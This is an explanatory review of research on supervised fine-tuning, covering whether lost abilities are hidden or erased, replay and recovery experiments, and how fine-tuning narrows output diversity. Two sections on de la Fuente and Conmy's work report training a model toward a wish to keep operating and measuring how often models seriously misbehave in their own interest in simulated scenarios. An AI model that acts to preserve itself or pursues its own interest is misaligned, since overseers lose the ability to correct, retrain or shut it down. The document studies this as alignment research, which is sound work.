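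Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. Their score measures how much two models agree about which paragraphs are most alike. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model scored 0.94 against the base model and the SFT model scored 0.56. The score can detect a broad internal change on text unrelated to the training, but not whether that change affects the model's answers.

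## Whether abilities are erased or hidden by a borrowed style

A lower benchmark score after SFT doesn't show whether the model has lost an ability or still has it but no longer uses it when a question calls for it. A developer can bring back a hidden ability with a different prompt or a little training on unrelated text, but the model would have to relearn an erased one.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave an early reason to think that fine-tuning only hides some abilities. They changed the prompt and recovered abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. Changing the prompt doesn't alter the weights, so the tuned model must still have had those abilities.

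*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found the same for facts. The researchers trained a model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts had gone, the researchers retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half, which covered facts the retraining couldn't have taught. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and copies from the end of training to 96%. The model had kept nearly all the facts and mainly lost the habit of giving them in reply to that kind of question.

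This design works well for facts that don't follow from one another, but less well for mathematics, because practice on half of a set of problems could teach a model to solve the other half. A test for hidden mathematical skills needs recovery data that contains no mathematics.

### Students trained on another model's chat answers

Experiments in 2026 on off-model SFT came close to such a test. The researchers collected answers from several teacher models to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and trained students on them with LoRA. The students included Qwen models with 4 to 235 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers tested them on IFEval, MMLU, the competition problems in MATH-500, and a set of Olympiad problems, using 200 questions from each.

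The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU, but some did much worse on the two mathematics tests. The loss varied a lot between student-teacher pairs. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas a competition problem usually takes a long chain of reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder problems. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training prompts made no difference, so the students weren't just copying badly solved examples.

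Of the four explanations the researchers considered, the idea that a student sinks to the level of a weaker teacher doesn't account for the loss, though a weak teacher may do some extra harm. Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. A line fitted across the pairs predicted a substantial loss when teacher and student were equally good, and no loss only if the teacher scored about 13 points higher. Most of the relation between teacher strength and loss came from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and tended to harm their students. Without them the correlation dropped to 0.389.

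Another explanation was that improbable text changes the weights erratically, which resembles the view that a few improbable tokens cause most of the damage. But the perplexity of the teacher's answers under the student correlated only weakly with the student's loss of ability. Students trained on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers also lost much less ability than those trained on chat answers, even though the lists had higher perplexity. The comparison is imperfect because each list added at most ten numbers, which gave the student less text to imitate.

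If off-model training only added noise to the weights, it should make the model worse in every context. To test this, the researchers trained the student on an equal mix of its own answers and the teacher's. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) labelled the student's answers mode A and the teacher's mode B. The trained student was worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A, which rules out a general loss of reasoning in that model. However, the mode A examples also acted as replay, meaning that they reinforced the student's original behavior during training. The test therefore shows that the damage can stay within one context, but ordinary off-model training, which lacks these examples, might spread it more widely.

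### The case for an unfamiliar reasoning style

The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it isn't good at using. By style they mean how a model habitually solves problems, including how it breaks them into steps, what it checks and how it writes the steps down. Qwen models, for example, normally format mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, but stopped after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. RL had trained these students to reason in their own style, but not in Llama's.

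The strongest evidence that abilities were hidden rather than erased is that the loss was easy to reverse. The researchers briefly fine-tuned students trained on Llama 8B's answers on general chat answers that each student had written before that training. Performance usually recovered quickly. A small set of everyday chat answers could hardly have taught Olympiad mathematics, so most students must have kept much of the skill.

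Beginning the Qwen student's response with text it had generated before fine-tuning also helped. The same openings helped Llama models much less, so the extra benefit to the Qwen student probably came from returning it to its earlier approach rather than from revealing part of the solution.

Two other tests kept the teacher's style away from the student's reasoning. The first used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can answer with or without written reasoning. When the researchers trained them on off-model answers with reasoning turned off, then tested them with it turned on, the models lost less ability. In the second test, the researchers added ten examples of Llama's answers to each training prompt, so that the style depended on the prompt. They then removed the examples before testing. This reduced the loss more for Qwen 235B and DeepSeek than for Llama 70B and Qwen 4B. Ten examples of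 Qwen's answers, used as a control, never prevented the loss.

### What the style explanation leaves open

An unfamiliar tone isn't enough to cause the damage. In one experiment, models answered in the voice of a pirate and were then trained on those answers without the instruction to talk like one. They lost little or nothing, apart from a drop on IFEval, which penalises some features of pirate speech. The explanation therefore depends on deeper habits of reasoning, which are harder to measure than formatting or tone.

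Recovery was also incomplete in places. When Qwen 30B had up to 64 attempts at each Olympiad problem, the gap between the original and the Llama-trained version narrowed but didn't close. The narrowing is weak evidence that the ability was hidden rather than erased, because the gap between any two models tends to shrink as both approach a perfect score. RL on Olympiad problems should reinforce the old way of reasoning whenever it appears, but it gave mixed results. The researchers suspect that better settings would have recovered more.

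LoRA might make damage look shallower than it is, because it may weaken old circuits without overwriting them. With full fine-tuning, the Qwen students still recovered all their performance after training on their own answers, but Llama 70B recovered only partly. Llama 70B also got worse in both modes of the system-prompt test. The researchers suggest that it had trouble distinguishing its own answers from those of a smaller model in its family, but they don't know why this would matter only in full fine-tuning.

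In informal follow-up tests, DPO, which trains on rejected answers as well as preferred ones, caused no such loss, perhaps because the teacher's style appeared in both and cancelled out. But models also learned less from it. A Qwen model trained with DPO to prefer pirate answers over normal ones, all written by Llama 8B, didn't learn to talk like a pirate. With a weaker penalty for moving away from its starting point, it sometimes talked like one, but it also produced long strings of repeated symbols.

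### The same content from different writers

Chat answers from two models differ in content as well as style. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, controlled for much of the difference in content. They trained Qwen3.5-4B to show one of two traits, concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep operating. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses, and then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B rewrote them to make the reasons for the trait more explicit.

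The student scored between 72.7% and 74.2% on GPQA before training. After training on its own rewrites, it scored 67.2% with the animal-welfare data and 68.9% with the self-preservation data. Rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the same family, gave almost the same scores, 67.5% and 69.4%. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 5 lowered the score to between 57.1% and 60.4%. Huang and colleagues also found that a related model did no more harm than the student itself when it supplied the style of co-written answers.

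The student's own rewrites also taught both traits less strongly than GPT-4.1's did. Some of their advantage on GPQA may therefore come from the student learning less, just as a lower learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting.

Across the four writers, the loss on GPQA was larger when the rewrites were less probable under the student model. This could be compatible with the weak correlation with perplexity in the chat experiments. Differences in perplexity come largely from style when the prompts and initial responses are the same, but many other things also contribute when chat answers are compared with number lists. De la Fuente and Conmy caution that their comparison is observational, because the writers differ in more than their distance from the student.

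The damage didn't appear on every test. With the animal-welfare data, MMLU scores did not clearly differ between the two writers, as in the chat experiments. But MATH scores, which dropped a lot in the chat experiments, fell by similar amounts whoever wrote the rewrites.

### Replay in the student's own words

De la Fuente and Conmy then tested replay on Qwen3-32B. They trained it on 9,963 Claude Opus responses, including reasoning, that applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. The training was meant to make the model less likely to act in its own interest, so they measured success by how often it seriously misbehaved in simulated scenarios. The replay data was 2,956 general instructions with Qwen3-32B's own answers. The table gives percentages, and lower misbehaviour is better.

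| Training data | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40–46 |
| Claude's responses | 48.0 | 2–3 |
| Qwen's own responses on the same philosophy | 60.6 | 12.1 |
| Claude's responses mixed with Qwen's replay | 68.7 | 4.0 |
| Claude's responses first, Qwen's replay afterwards | 71.2 | 41.0 |

Mixing in replay from the start preserved nearly all of the model's GPQA score and the trained behaviour. Adding replay only afterwards also restored the score, which suggests that the ability had survived, but the trained behaviour almost disappeared. That result came from a separate, earlier run, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

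Which model wrote the replay answers also mattered. In a single run where Sonnet answered the same general instructions, GPQA accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 71.7% with Qwen's answers. Misbehaviour was close to zero in both cases. General instructions therefore weren't enough to protect the ability, at least when Sonnet answered them.

Much of the loss came from questions the model never finished. With Sonnet's replay, it gave a final answer to 52.5% of the questions, compared with 99.0% with Qwen's. It was right on about 74% of the questions it did answer, slightly more than the model with Qwen's replay. That figure overstates its ability, because tuned models tend to finish the easier questions. When de la Fuente and Conmy compared tuned models with the base model on the same completed questions, the tuned models were still less accurate. A longer response limit would not have helped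 much, because the models that gave an answer finished long before reaching the limit.

A follow-up test showed that the new behaviour could be fragile too. It used two published versions of Qwen3-32B that had been taught the same philosophy, one from responses alone and the other starting with documents about it. After further training on the model's own answers to ordinary prompts, the first version lost up to 88% of its earlier reduction in misbehaviour and the second lost up to 39%. GPQA scores rose during the same training.

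### How a preferred wording can change an answer

In the linear model of *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, correct examples that favour one style can cause forgetting, and the equations show how. Each prompt is a vector $x$ with one right answer out of two, say yes or no, and $M$ different tokens can express each answer. Token $a$ has a weight vector $w_a$ and gets the score $\langle w_a, x \rangle$, and the model outputs the token with the highest score. The analysis splits the weights of each token into two parts:

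$$w_a = \alpha^{(b)} + \beta_a$$

Here $\alpha^{(b)}$ is the average over all the tokens that express answer $b$, and $\beta_a$ is what makes one wording more or less likely than the others. The model answers yes when

$$\langle \alpha^{(\text{yes})} - \alpha^{(\text{no})}, x \rangle + \max_{a \in \text{yes}} \langle \beta_a, x \rangle - \max_{a \in \text{no}} \langle \beta_a, x \rangle > 0$$

The first term represents the model's knowledge of the right answer, and the other two depend only on wording. Suppose the right answer is yes. Both wordings of yes score 1, and both wordings of no score 0. If training then moves the two wordings of no to 1.5 and −1.5, their average is still 0, but the highest-scoring token now means no. A model that sampled from its probabilities would still answer yes 54% of the time.

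For the same weights and prompt, SFT and RL push the first term in the same direction. They differ in the $\beta_a$, because only SFT copies the teacher's favourite wording. If the model starts without a preference, the average SFT step changes $\beta_a$ by

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left(\rho(a) - \frac{1}{M}\right)\mu$$

plus a part along the direction that separates yes from no. Here $\rho(a)$ is how often the teacher uses token $a$ when giving that answer, and $\mu$ is the average prompt of the new task. The preference therefore spreads to old prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt.

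The paper proves that a model with perfect accuracy on an old task will start to make errors on both tasks if $\mu$ isn't zero and the teacher prefers one answer to the other. In simulations of eight successive tasks, setting $\mu$ to zero or giving the teacher no preference removed the gap between SFT and RL under average updates. SFT on small samples still made more errors than RL.

These errors fall to zero on both tasks if SFT continues with small enough steps, even though the old prompts never return. Both tasks have the same rule for the right answer, so learning the new one keeps strengthening what the old one depends on. Real tasks rarely share a rule so exactly. The model also outputs only one token, so it can show how a favourite phrase displaces a right answer but not how an unfamiliar way of reasoning leads to a wrong one.

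### Going back to the base model for the final answer

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* instead leaves the tuned model as it is. General ability fell by an average of 33.2 points across its 19 pairs of base and tuned models, with the tuned models specialised in mathematics, programming or nutrition. Without two of the nutrition tests, the average fall is 23.7 points. In those tests, models that had learned to estimate the nutrients in a meal from English descriptions recognised that a query had nothing to do with food only 22.6% of the time, down from 98.8%, and replied in the language of a non-English query 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3%.

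The language result looks more like a hidden ability than a lost one. The tuned models almost never replied in other languages, but they must still have understood a good deal of them, because their estimates for meals described in those languages had an average error of 59.6, compared with 85.6 for the base models.

In the remedy, the tuned model answers the query first. The base model then receives the query and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final response. This kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general performance. On the 2024 AIME, for instance, the base models averaged 11.3%, the tuned models 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. The method needs no training, but it requires running both models for every query.

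This success doesn't show that the tuned weights kept the old abilities, because the base model supplies them. A control suggests the weights may have lost them. When the tuned nutrition models received their own answers and the same instruction, they recognised unrelated queries only 17.9% of the time and matched the query's language 1.3% of the time. If the abilities were still there, this prompt didn't bring them out.

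### Telling hidden ability from rapid relearning

Recovering an ability without any training is better evidence that it was hidden than relearning it quickly, because a model might also relearn quickly from what is left of an ability. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts, and its recall of previously known facts collapsed. They then subtracted the largest component, a single direction, from the total change in each weight matrix. This brought back most of the old facts, while subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

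The researchers attribute this to the new facts pushing the model's internal states for all facts in the same direction, toward the new answers. The states for the old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model no longer gives the old answers. A slower change, different for each fact, remained after the edit, and the researchers regard only this change as lasting loss.

If recovering an ability requires training, the training data must not contain what the test measures, and a control model that never had the ability should get the same training. In the off-model chat experiments, for example, the control could be a model that had always been weak at mathematics, trained on the Qwen students' old chat answers. If its Olympiad score rose as much as theirs, it would have learned something from the answers, and the students' recovery would be weaker evidence of a hidden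 skill.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much a model learns during such training. They add up how far the loss on each example, just before the model trains on it, exceeds the final model's average loss on new examples:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Suppose a model is retrained on 1,000 examples to recover an ability, and its loss per example falls from 2 nats to 0.5. The total loss above 0.5, summed over all the examples, is at most 15 nats if the fall takes only ten examples, and about 750 if the loss falls steadily throughout. A small total suggests that the ability was already there but doesn't prove it, because a few examples can also be enough to teach a simple new rule. Relearning an answer format can also add to the total early on.

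A single training run can also hide an ability first and erase it later. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French text deteriorated only after that. The model recovered French immediately when the language returned to the training data before this deterioration, but was much worse at relearning it afterwards.

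In a simpler experiment with an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues measured how both stages depend on the learning rate $\eta$. The number of steps needed to suppress a behaviour grew as $1/\eta$, and the number needed to erase the representation behind it grew as $1/\eta^2$. They attribute the suppression rate to a steady push and the erasure rate to accumulated random noise. With a learning rate ten times lower, suppression would therefore take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many. This may be another reason that fine-tuning at a low learning rate does less lasting damage, although the grammar experiments only removed old options and taught nothing new. In Qwen coding models trained on particular formatting habits, they found a similar gap between the two stages only in some cases.

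## Whether the outputs also become less varied

Tests on other tasks can't detect drift within the trained task. The B-heavy model in the three-answer example is more accurate than the base model but rarely gives the valid answer A. Someone who asks the question once may never notice this change. It matters more to a writer who wants ten ideas for a story, or to a developer whose program samples many solutions and checks each one.

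### Many good answers and one reference

In principle, SFT should preserve the variety in its training data, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the data's distribution. If two thirds of the good answers to a prompt are A and one third are B, the model with the lowest loss gives them in those proportions.

However, a dataset usually contains only one sample from that distribution for each prompt. Suppose many prompts have this same mix of good answers but only one reference each. A model that gives A and B the right probabilities has an average loss of 0.64 nats, while a model that memorises which answer goes with which prompt has a loss of zero. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the model towards near-certainty on every prompt, even though the dataset contains both answers.

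On the first pass through the data, the model hasn't seen the reference answers before and can't have memorised them, so the average update still follows the full distribution. From the second pass on, memorising them lowers the loss, so we would expect outputs to become less varied with more epochs.

### Entropy, distinct outputs and pass@k

Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. In the three-answer example, it is 0.90 nats for the base model, 0.80 for the trimmed model and 0.39 for the B-heavy one. Entropy can also fall without a loss of useful variety. Rejection sampling gives (2/3, 1/3, 0), whose entropy is only 0.64 nats because the wrong answer now has zero probability.

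Other measures compare sampled texts. The simplest is the number of different final answers to a prompt. *Distinct-3* is the share of three-word sequences that are unique. *Self-BLEU* measures how much the responses' wording overlaps, so a lower score means more variety. Comparing numerical representations of the responses' meanings can show whether different wordings express the same idea.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

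$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k always rises with $p$ on a single problem, but average pass@k across a set of problems can fall while average accuracy rises. For example, a model might solve each of ten problems 30% of the time before fine-tuning, then solve four of them 95% of the time and the other six 1% of the time afterward.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.0% | 76.0% | 99.7% |
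| After | 38.6% | 42.4% | 48.9% |

The tuned model is better on one try, but on six problems it keeps repeating its mistakes. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, describe this as a trade-off between the average error rate and its variance across problems. For two samples, average pass@2 is exactly one minus the square of the average error rate, minus the variance.

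Pass@k can also miss a large drift, because it depends only on how often the model is right. The B-heavy and trimmed models have the same pass@k for every $k$. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found a similar case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on school arithmetic. The model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied by distinct-3 after GRPO than after SFT on its own shortest correct answers, yet pass@32 was 96.9% after GRPO and 97.2% after SFT. GRPO also lowered entropy, while SFT raised it. But the SFT run was short and slightly lowered accuracy, so it doesn't show what happens when SFT teaches the task well.

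### Pass@k during longer training

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems paired with final answers but no reasoning.

| Epoch | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

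The model also became more confident in its preferred answers to test problems, and many of those answers were wrong. The effect was much weaker when the training data included reasoning. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five.

Dang and colleagues trained two small models on worked mathematics solutions for ten epochs and drew 100 samples for each test problem. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k for larger $k$ peaked early and then fell. The samples increasingly followed a single line of reasoning. Averaging the final weights with those from the end of the first epoch restored nearly all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. When they trained a 7B instruction-tuned model on a broader reasoning dataset, its outputs also became less varied, but pass@k rose more slowly instead of falling.

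*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent fall in pass@k, but its comparison covers models trained with RL, so it provides little evidence about SFT.

### Losses that leave room for other answers

If overconfidence is the problem, training could stop pushing an answer up once the model is likely enough to find it. Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose *Direct Coverage Optimization*, which maximises the chance that the reference answer appears at least once in $N$ samples:

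$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\big(1 - (1-p)^N\big)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the reference answer. The gradient equals the SFT gradient times a weight that shrinks as $p$ grows. With $N = 256$, the weight is 0.88 at a probability of 0.001, 0.21 at 0.01 and almost zero at 0.05. On problems with reasoning, five epochs of training with an approximate version ($N = 64$) gave a higher pass@64 than SFT (64.3% against 60.9%) but a lower pass@1 (7.8% against 9.9%). The method therefore suits developers who will sample many answers and can check them.

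Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the fact that SFT keeps taking probability from every alternative until none is left. Their method, GEM, changes the gradient on each logit from $p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]$ to

$$q_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y], \qquad q_k \propto p_k^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ below 1, $q$ is a sharpened version of the model's distribution, so the downward push falls more on the most likely alternatives and less on the unlikely ones. The upward push also shrinks sooner. When the B-heavy model gives B a probability of 0.9, SFT pushes B's logit up by 0.10, while GEM with $\beta = 0.7$ pushes it up by 0.03.

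If two thirds of the answers in the data are A and one third are B, GEM's optimum is about 62% A and 38% B, slightly more even than the data. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that this optimum minimises the reverse KL minus a reward for entropy. But when each prompt has only one reference answer, GEM's loss is still lowest when the model gives that answer all the probability, so GEM delays the collapse but doesn't remove its cause.

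When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on general chat data, entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with SFT. On a programming benchmark, single-answer accuracy was almost the same (32.6% and 32.7%), but pass@100 was 82.5% with GEM and 75.5% with SFT.

### A test of the common belief

Researchers often say that SFT makes outputs less varied, but earlier systematic evidence came mainly from small models of one family. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) tested the claim on six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model for one epoch on Alpaca, then sampled ten responses to each of 100 story openings and 129 short requests. Each cell below gives Self-BLEU, where lower means more varied, followed by a judge's quality score out of 5.

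| Training loss | Mistral 12B, stories | Mistral 12B, requests | Qwen3 8B, stories | Qwen3 8B, requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4 / 3.9 | 12.7 / 3.8 | 24.9 / 2.9 | 31.5 / 3.8 |
| SFT | 22.5 / 4.8 | 44.5 / 4.2 | 22.3 / 4.6 | 44.9 / 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 / 4.7 | 29.3 / 4.1 | 16.4 / 4.6 | 29.2 / 4.0 |
| GEM | 14.3 / 4.6 | 27.7 / 4.1 | 13.9 / 4.5 | 29.5 / 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.7 / 4.6 | 21.2 / 4.0 | 12.7 / 4.5 | 24.1 / 4.0 |

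SFT reduced variety in eleven of the twelve comparisons. The exception was Qwen3 on stories, probably because its earlier training made it try to reason step by step instead of continuing the story. In one example, the SFT-trained Mistral model answered ten requests for a joke with only five different jokes, and it told one of them four times.

The models saw each example only once, so memorising repeated references can't be the whole explanation. Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes. The model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets some of what it learned before. They use focal loss, which comes from computer vision, against the neglect of rare patterns. For a demonstrated token with probability $p$, it multiplies the SFT gradient by

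$$g(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1} \log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, the weight $g(p)$ is about 1.3 when $p$ is 0.1 and 0.004 when $p$ is 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens the model doesn't yet predict well. The paper uses GEM to counter forgetting and proves that GEM is equivalent to ordinary SFT on the sharpened distribution $q$. The paper's own loss, TOFU (Tempered Focal), multiplies GEM's gradient by $g(p)$.

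TOFU gave more variety than GEM on every model, at similar quality. This is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence for the two causes, because focal loss and GEM both weaken updates on tokens that the model already predicts well, which would limit overconfidence whatever its origin. Models trained with TOFU and with SFT scored about the same on two tests of factual knowledge, so the extra variety came with no visible gain in retained knowledge.

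In mathematics, TOFU raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 tries from 30.9% to 38.6% on one benchmark, while average accuracy fell from 15.1% to 14.7%. But Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the SFT model at a temperature of 1.0 and the TOFU model at 0.3. Temperature affects both accuracy and variety, so a fair comparison would test each model at several temperatures.

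### The variety in the training data

A better loss function can't supply answers that the data lacks and the model rarely gives. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open 7B model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. SFT on 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teachers reduced the base model's variety in meaning by 62%. The developers then trained that model on examples from a wider range of sources, which brought the reduction down to 38%. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as reduce it, although the two datasets differed in more than the number of sources. In models that went straight from the base to RL, the reduction was 7%.

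Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the decline remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming less varied, but only 38% remained on a programming benchmark.

Adding more references per prompt helps only if they differ. In *Reasoning Path Divergence*, Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025) started with mathematics problems that each had at least ten model-written solutions. For 58% of the problems, all the solutions used essentially the same strategy. They then fine-tuned a 4B model on 300 solutions. Three randomly chosen solutions to each of 100 problems worked no better than one solution to each of 300 (a pass@16 of 77.2% against 77.4% on hard competition problems). When the problems and solutions were chosen for their different strategies, pass@16 rose to 79.3%. The choice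 of problems contributed more to this gain than the choice of solutions.

### Where narrowing helps and where it harms

Sometimes narrowing is the purpose of fine-tuning. Software that reads a model's tool calls needs one exact format, and a sum has only one correct answer. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), encouraging variety by rewarding entropy at every token lowered average accuracy from 51.3% to 50.4%, while rewarding entropy only at the 20% of tokens where the model was least certain raised accuracy to 52.3%.

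Creative work is a harder case. In the Olmo 3 study, a judge preferred the fully trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the stories for a given prompt had become 63% less varied in meaning. A measure based on wording would not have detected this change, because the stories' vocabulary grew more varied. The training helps someone who wants one good story, but many people who use the same prompt may get very similar stories. On questions about contested topics, the reasoning model's answers became 78% less varied, which could leave users with a narrower range of views.

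Narrowing can also hamper later RL, which can reinforce only the answers that the model samples. Dang and colleagues prove this for a simple case with several equally good options and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, RL settles on one good option. With a penalty, it keeps the good options in their initial proportions, so it can't recover variety that SFT has removed. In their experiments, RL improved faster from the averaged weights than from the final SFT weights. Ju and colleagues found that the model trained on varied solutions still scored higher after RL, with 61.2% against 56.7% on a single try.

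SFT can also give RL a wider range of correct solutions to reinforce. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites studies in which SFT increased the number of different correct solutions a model could produce. A teacher's answers can introduce a method that the student would almost never have sampled, even if they reduce variety among the methods it already used.

### Variety and forgetting

Some methods improve both variety and retention. GEM reduced the average drop in scores on six general benchmarks from 1.5 points to 0.3. It also changed the weights less than SFT did at the same learning rate, so SFT with smaller weight changes might have achieved part of this improvement. Proximal SFT, which limits how fast a token's probability can rise, also avoids the collapse in entropy that long SFT runs can cause.

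But a model that forgets little can still produce less varied outputs. RL usually causes little forgetting, yet GRPO narrowed the outputs in the arithmetic experiment of Rath and colleagues. On-policy self-distillation can also reduce variety. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a teacher that is given one of the model's own correct answers. The teacher favours responses that resemble this answer, which is usually of a common kind, so common kinds of answer become even more common. The models trained this way matched or beat RL-trained models in average accuracy but gained less from extra samples.

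Methods that give less weight to improbable tokens can work against variety, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning does by favouring tokens the model already rates as probable. *Light-IF* (2025), which prepares models for RL, tries to preserve entropy by training mainly on high-loss tokens and leaving out those where the model is uncertain. The tokens it trains on resemble the confident conflicts that Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning avoids to reduce forgetting.
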